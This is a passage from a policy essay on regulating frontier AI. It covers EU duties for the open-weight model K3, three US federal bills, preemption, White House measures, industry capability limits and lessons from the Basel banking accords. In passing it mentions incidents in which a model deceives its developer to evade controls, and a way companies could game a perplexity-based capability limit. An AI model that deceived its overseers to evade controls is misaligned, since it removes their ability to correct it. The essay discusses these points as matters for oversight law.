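| **Moonshot** | A provider's duties, probably including those for systemic risk | Probably none, because K3 is probably below the compute limit |
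| **The repository that stores the weights** | None | None |
| **A host of an unchanged copy** | None | None |
| **A company that modifies K3** | A provider's duties if it passes the one-third test and offers the result in the EU | None, unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations |
| **A private user** | None | None |

Only Moonshot, then, clearly has a duty to reduce the danger K3 poses, and it can now do little to reduce it. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the Commission asked for a recall of K3, Moonshot could close its download page and end its agreements with large hosts. It could not delete anyone's copy, and its standard licence has no clause that lets it withdraw permission.

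The Commission has started to use its powers. Huxiu reports that the Commission confirmed on 29 August that it had sent formal requests for information about systemic risk to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish the full list, so the public does not know whether Moonshot received a request.

### When a downloadable model has already crossed a threshold

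K3 makes the marginal-risk argument less hypothetical. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In the same month, OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, so a model that anyone can download may have reached roughly the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards, though nobody appears to have tested K3 against OpenAI's definition.

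Suppose a covered developer has a model about as capable as K3 and wants to drop its cyber filters, because an attacker could simply use K3. The answer depends on the law and the safeguard:

- **The EU, for protection against theft:** the Code lets a signatory relax if its model is inferior to the downloadable one.
- **The EU, for filters, refusals and monitoring:** the law probably forbids relaxing if the developer's own model would then pose an unacceptable risk, but no provision settles whether K3 counts in that judgement.
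- **California and New York:** neither law sets a minimum, so the developer may relax by changing its framework or using a competitor clause in it.

This would not help a company whose model is well ahead of K3. On the Chrome test, the best closed models used about half of the flaws to run their own code, while K3 used none. Filters on those models still withhold a capability that no downloadable model offered in July. If a company cited K3 as a reason to remove the filters, it would be weakening protection against attacks that K3 could not carry out.

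The commercial argument is different, since K3 can take customers without matching the best models. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Legislators could still do much about this by requiring every host above a certain size to apply the same filters and monitoring to any model of a given ability, whoever trained it. A bank that moved from a closed model to K3 would then find similar restrictions, and its host would bear similar costs, so any price advantage K3 kept would not come from a lack of safeguards.

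A legal duty on companies that host K3 would do less to restore the safeguards the model has made less useful, because an attacker can run a private copy. If B300 chips rent for $5 an hour each, the eight needed to run one would cost about $40 an hour. That would deter most people but not a well-funded group.

In the earlier invented example, an unprotected model raised the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 to 3 in 1,000. Suppose half of that increase comes from people who would only use a hosted service. If closed developers filter their models and hosts don't, those people go to a host, and the chance stays at 3 in 1,000. If both filter perfectly, the chance falls to 2 in 1,000. A duty on hosts would restore part of the value of closed developers' filters. The other half of the increase comes from people with their own copies, and only a rule that applied before release could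 have prevented it.

### The dispute over rules for open releases

The case for testing open-weight models before release rests mainly on the permanence of mistakes, since a company that finds a flaw in a closed model can patch it the same day. Amodei and Newsom both want tests before release, and Newsom's proposal would cover developers that publish weights. Illinois has moved a little in this direction. According to Huxiu, the state's new AI safety law lists both development and deployment as triggers and requires annual outside audits, but the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

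Some of the opposition to open weights has other motives. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, who called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. In Washington, the complaint against Moonshot has been about theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it in July of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from copying, China Money Network reports. Sanctions might lead American hosts to drop K3, but they would not require safeguards on it or on an equally capable model from a company not accused of copying.

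*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes how K3 set off an argument in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) opposes a ban, arguing that developers elsewhere would go on using the models, so American researchers would fall behind while attackers kept their access. It adds that defenders need open models too, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to the breach by OpenAI's model.

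Open weights also help competition. Harvey could adapt K3 to legal work without asking a rival for permission, and if every strong model were closed, a few companies would have more control over prices and terms. A costly test before release would burden universities and small laboratories most, and they are among the most likely to publish their weights.

These are good arguments against a ban on using a model that is already public. They are weaker against a test before release, when attackers do not yet have access. If an equally dangerous model is already public, delaying another one protects very few people and deprives researchers of something useful. The test is most useful for the first open-weight model to cross a threshold, which a small laboratory is unlikely to train.

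Independent scrutiny is perhaps the strongest argument for openness. Under the Code, publishing the weights counts as one way to give outside evaluators access. Researchers with the weights can run any test they like without the developer's consent, whereas UK AISI and CAISI had to limit their tests while Moonshot controlled the only copy. But a developer could also allow this without a public download, by giving the weights to a few evaluators some weeks before release, when a bad result could still stop it.

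## Ways to widen the rules

A new rule could cover developers that existing laws miss, set the level of protection that those laws leave to each company, or both. A US federal statute could do much of both, because most frontier developers are American and many of the others want American customers. The President can act faster than Congress but less evenly. Companies can agree on limits among themselves, and governments can use access to their markets to bring foreign developers under the rules.

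### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July with four colleagues, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

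| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety level** | No binding federal standard | Each model needs approval before release | Models must meet standards that the government sets |
| **Testing** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Stronger state laws** | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
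| **Party support** | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

FRONTIER would add federal auditing but leave a developer's thresholds largely to the developer. The July version gave a new Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to propose or write rules on several subjects, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Such rules can specify what a framework must cover without limiting how dangerous a model may be. A company could still relax a threshold because a rival had, though an auditor would see the change and the government could block the model if it looked dangerous enough.

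The July text of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) was stricter than California's in one useful respect, because it treated the theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. It also defined "AI-related development expenditures". A law that sorted companies by spending instead of revenue would cover a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing.

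MONITOR would bar developers from releasing unapproved models, so the safety level would depend on what the regulator approved. If the regulator let company B release a model with weak filters, company A would cite that decision when it asked to weaken its own. The regulator would need published criteria to stop each lenient decision from lowering the safety level for the next applicant.

SAFE AI comes closest to setting a required level of safety in law. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. It would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI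 research.

A limit on growth addresses a company's fear of falling behind, which ordinary safeguards do not. A company that stops for six months to build protections usually loses six months to its rivals. If the law also capped how far rivals could advance in that time, the company would lose less by stopping.

SAFE AI's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of its other provisions would not apply until 18 months after it passed. If effective computing grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, developers would have 27 times as much by then.

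Even then, an agency would have to write the standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control sets biosafety levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months. A company could not respond to a rival by publishing a weaker scale, but it could dispute where its model belonged on the agencies' scale. Anthropic's trouble with its own biological tests suggests that many such disputes would be hard to settle.

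Enforcement depends heavily on who does the testing. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would have private assessors examine models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the worry about private auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors whom factories chose and paid often recorded pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and made them subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that broke the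 limit, and the factories polluted less. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers, so who picks and pays them may matter as much as what the statute requires them to check.

None of the three bills could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or collect a fine from a foreign developer with no American business.

### Whether a federal law should displace state laws

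In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal framework to replace them. The White House followed with recommendations to Congress in March 2026, which CSIS discusses. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so the states kept legislating. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* describes the administration's first intervention after the order, against a fairly light transparency bill from a Republican legislator. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in May.

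In June, Obernolte and Trahan then circulated a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop frontier models. The bar covered training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Trahan's office replied to critics in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would make leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers national standards.

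The draft was stronger than the state laws in some places and weaker in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike the state definitions, did not require all the harm to come from a single incident. But the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, while California's lighter duties have no revenue minimum. It also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, though the July bill put them back.

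In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. Some conservatives disliked preemption too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The July version of FRONTIER narrowed its preemption clause to bar only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* interprets it as also displacing the existing California, New York and Illinois laws. A Senate draft in September combined a duty of care and a power to block models with a clause overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington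 block unsafe models*). But by December, none of the three current proposals displaced stronger state laws. Jacobs describes SAFE AI as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

A federal law that preempts state rules never produces more protection than a federal floor set at the same level, and it sometimes produces less. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and the strictest large state requires 3. Companies sell the same frontier models nationwide, so without a federal law most would meet the state's 3 everywhere. A federal law set at 5 raises that to 5, with or without preemption. If the state later moves to 7, a floor lets the national level rise to 7, while preemption holds it at 5. If the federal level is only 2, a floor leaves the state's 3 in place, while preemption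 lowers the national level to 2.

Supporters of preemption have two better arguments. First, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law has to be preemptive because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The costs are real when state requirements conflict, but modest when one state copies another's text, as New York largely did. Second, companies might accept a federal level of 6 in exchange for preemption but fight anything above 2 without it. That could be a good trade at first, but it gets worse each year that Congress fails to update the federal level.

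Car emissions law offers a possible compromise. For decades, federal law barred states from setting their own standards but let California seek permission to go further, and other states could adopt California's rules. Manufacturers therefore faced two standards instead of 50. But the arrangement was vulnerable to politics. In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions revoking several of California's permissions.

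For now the state laws remain in force. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for binding standards that government, not companies, sets, and asked that states keep the right to go further. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which probably helps that position, but a bill still needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

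### What the White House has done without Congress

On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

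The accord includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but not the Chinese developers, and any signatory can leave. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps sue a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the commitments, but a company that withdrew openly would deceive nobody. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) supports independent monitors inside the companies and argues that legislation is necessary to require them of everyone.

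On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had asked for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

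The June measure was about as binding as regulation can be, but it applied only to Anthropic. In the hypothetical game between two developers, A earned $70 million and B earned $120 million when only A kept its safeguards. An order that takes only A's model off the market pushes both companies towards that result, whatever A would have chosen. The June order's nineteen days were too few to decide a race, but a longer order could lead A's customers to switch to a company with weaker protections.

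If B believes that any equally dangerous model will get the same treatment, the order works much like a general rule, and B has a reason to improve its safeguards before release. If B thinks the order reflected publicity, politics or Anthropic's candour about its own test results, B may decide to say less about what its models can do. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so a rival would have had trouble telling which belief was right.

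Export-control law makes such one-sided measures fairly easy, because the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, covering certain chips for China, and published a general rule about six weeks later. An emergency power over AI models could follow the same order, halting one company immediately and setting a short deadline for applying the same test to every comparable model.

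### Limits that companies set together

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different way to bind everyone. They want the leading laboratories to agree on limits, which would change over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

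Their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss discussed earlier, so it also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate, but warned that the measure is easy to game. A company could stay under a limit by training its model on less of the kind of text the test uses, so that it predicted that text worse, and then making up the lost ability with reinforcement learning. To prevent this, an outsider would need to test companies' models with several measures.

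Such an agreement suits the companies in the earlier example that would keep their safeguards if they expected rivals to do the same. It gives each company a reason to expect that, and it could start without waiting for Congress. It does little to stop a company that would earn more by relaxing its safeguards alone, because no signatory can fine another. It also doesn't bind developers that decline to join, in China or elsewhere.

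Competition law may restrict these agreements too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks much like one. Safety is not a general excuse for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court ruled that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too dangerous.

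Europe has been more open to agreements with public benefits. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to stop selling their least efficient models, although customers lost some cheap options. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies therefore have a reasonable chance of approval if they jointly raise a minimum standard, but they risk a fine if they agree not to exceed one. A limit on AI capability falls between these cases, since it would protect outsiders but also keep better products from customers.

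Sharing test methods and information about threats is legally safer than a joint pause. The June draft in Congress would have renewed a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information on cyber threats without antitrust concerns, the American Action Forum notes. The law would not cover a joint pause. Legislators could exempt a pause supervised by a regulator, or have the regulator impose the limit directly. SAFE AI's power to cap the growth of capabilities would allow the second option, which requires no agreement between companies.

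### Bringing in other countries

A government can reach a foreign developer by making safeguards a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does. Whether this works depends on how much the developer earns there. Suppose adequate safeguards cost a foreign company $40 million a year. If it earns $30 million a year in the markets that require them, it is better off leaving. If more countries adopt the condition and the company earns $60 million a year in those markets, it is better off complying. Each country that joins therefore makes the condition more effective for the others, at least against companies that care about sales.

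*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposed a new international body that would certify countries instead of companies. Participating countries would agree on minimum standards, each government would license and inspect the developers in its territory, and the body would check whether the government was doing so properly. Members could then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and to export specialised chips to them.

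Aviation works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign governments on how well they oversee their airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and until it restored the rating in September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States. So every Mexican airline, including those with good safety records, had a reason to want better government inspectors.

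The same pressure would be harder to apply to AI, because a product's seller may not know which model wrote its software, whereas an inspector can see where an aircraft comes from. Trager and colleagues also leave out military AI, so a government could move sensitive work there to avoid the rules. The chip condition is more promising because advanced chips come from few suppliers, though DeepSeek's progress suggests that a country can do a lot with fewer chips. The plan doesn't deal with open-weight models after release, though it gives their home governments a reason to test them beforehand.

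Countries that already trust each other's regulators could start with mutual recognition, in which one accepts the other's inspections as its own. The United States and the EU have done this for most medicine factories since 2019. An AI company might submit the same risk assessment to both sides instead of preparing two. Recognition saves money without lowering protection only if the standards are similar. Otherwise each developer picks the most lenient regulator, and protection across the group falls to that regulator's level.

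A treaty could set the common minimum. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but contains no capability thresholds. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more useful precedent. It phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. Its task was easier because affordable substitutes for the chemicals soon existed. Governments would also need much more intrusive checks to find a secret training run than to find a factory making refrigerants. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology executives urged the United Nations to act in September, but no treaty on frontier models has followed.

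### The experience of the Basel accords

Bank regulators have tried a common international capital minimum for almost 40 years. Banks earn more when they fund their loans with borrowed money, but a bank with little capital of its own fails more easily and can hurt others when it does. In the 1980s, American and British regulators wanted higher capital, and their banks complained that Japanese rivals operated with less. In 1987 the two governments agreed on a joint standard that foreign banks might have to meet to do business in New York and London, and Japan soon joined the talks.

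The Basel Committee, a group of regulators from a dozen countries, adopted its first accord on bank capital in July 1988 to make banks safer and reduce competitive inequality among them. An international bank had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of its assets, after weighting them for risk. An ordinary business loan of $100 counted in full and needed $8 of capital, while a home mortgage of the same size usually counted for half and needed $4. The committee had no power to enforce the rule, but more than 100 countries eventually wrote it into their own laws.

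The first aim was met reasonably well. Patricia Jackson and colleagues, in a 1999 study for the committee, found that the average capital ratio at major banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. They could not fully separate the accord's effect from that of investor pressure, and the 2008 financial crisis showed that the required capital had been too low.

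The accord did much less to equalise competition. Japan won permission for its banks to count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which was worth a great deal while Japanese share prices were rising fast. John Wagster studied the share prices of international banks around the negotiations and concluded in 1996 that the accord had not removed the Japanese banks' cost advantage. Hal Scott and Shinsaku Iwahara had reached a similar view in 1994, arguing that taxes, accounting rules and the likelihood of a government rescue mattered too much for one ratio to make competition equal.

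From the mid-2000s, the Basel rules let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, so the banks partly set their own capital requirements. In 2013 the Basel Committee had 32 banks assess the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank with a 10 per cent capital ratio to anywhere between 8 and 12 per cent. In response, the committee decided in 2017 that the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own model can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. AI regulators would face a similar problem if developers chose their own tests. They could allow this but also require a minimum result on a common test.

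Governments have been slow to apply the 2017 changes. In January 2025, British regulators postponed them to 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. The EU postponed the part on trading risks because it was concerned about its banks' competitiveness. The common rule had taken some decisions away from individual banks, but regulators now had the same incentive to wait for rivals.

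### Entrenchment, and minimums that become maximums

Critics often argue that uniform rules protect large companies, since paperwork takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors. Websites mostly kept the big vendors and dropped small ones, so the market for those vendors became about 17 per cent more concentrated.

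Legislators can respond by scaling the duties to the developer's size. The July version of FRONTIER set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and one sponsor said it targeted only a handful of companies. Scaling works well for paperwork but less well for safeguards, because exempting a small company with a dangerous model recreates the unregulated third developer. It would be better to keep the safeguards and share their cost. For instance, a public testing centre that charged fees in proportion to revenue would remove much of small companies' disadvantage without lowering the standard.

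A second worry is that companies and legislators will treat the minimum as enough. The German carmakers, for example, agreed not to clean exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Preemption can produce the same result by law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than FRONTIER, could forestall stronger rules later, and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill's triggers are 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that Commerce would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model.

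Companies don't always settle at a legal minimum. Banks' capital ratios averaged 11.2 per cent in 1996, well above the required 8, and countries such as Switzerland later set national requirements above the international ones. But investors and lenders had a direct interest in whether a bank might fail. Customers have a weaker interest in whether a chatbot would help someone else build a weapon, and they can't easily check. AI companies may therefore stay closer to the minimum than banks did. OpenAI's costly new monitoring in August is a counterexample, though it followed a serious breach.

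A statute can prevent its minimum from becoming a legal maximum by leaving states free to require more and by stating that compliance is no defence if a company knew its model was dangerous. Companies may still have commercial reasons to do no more than the minimum. Reducing that problem requires a regulator that can raise the minimum as models improve, without waiting for a new statute. Common standards can be slow to change otherwise. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, took 16 years to replace its first accord.
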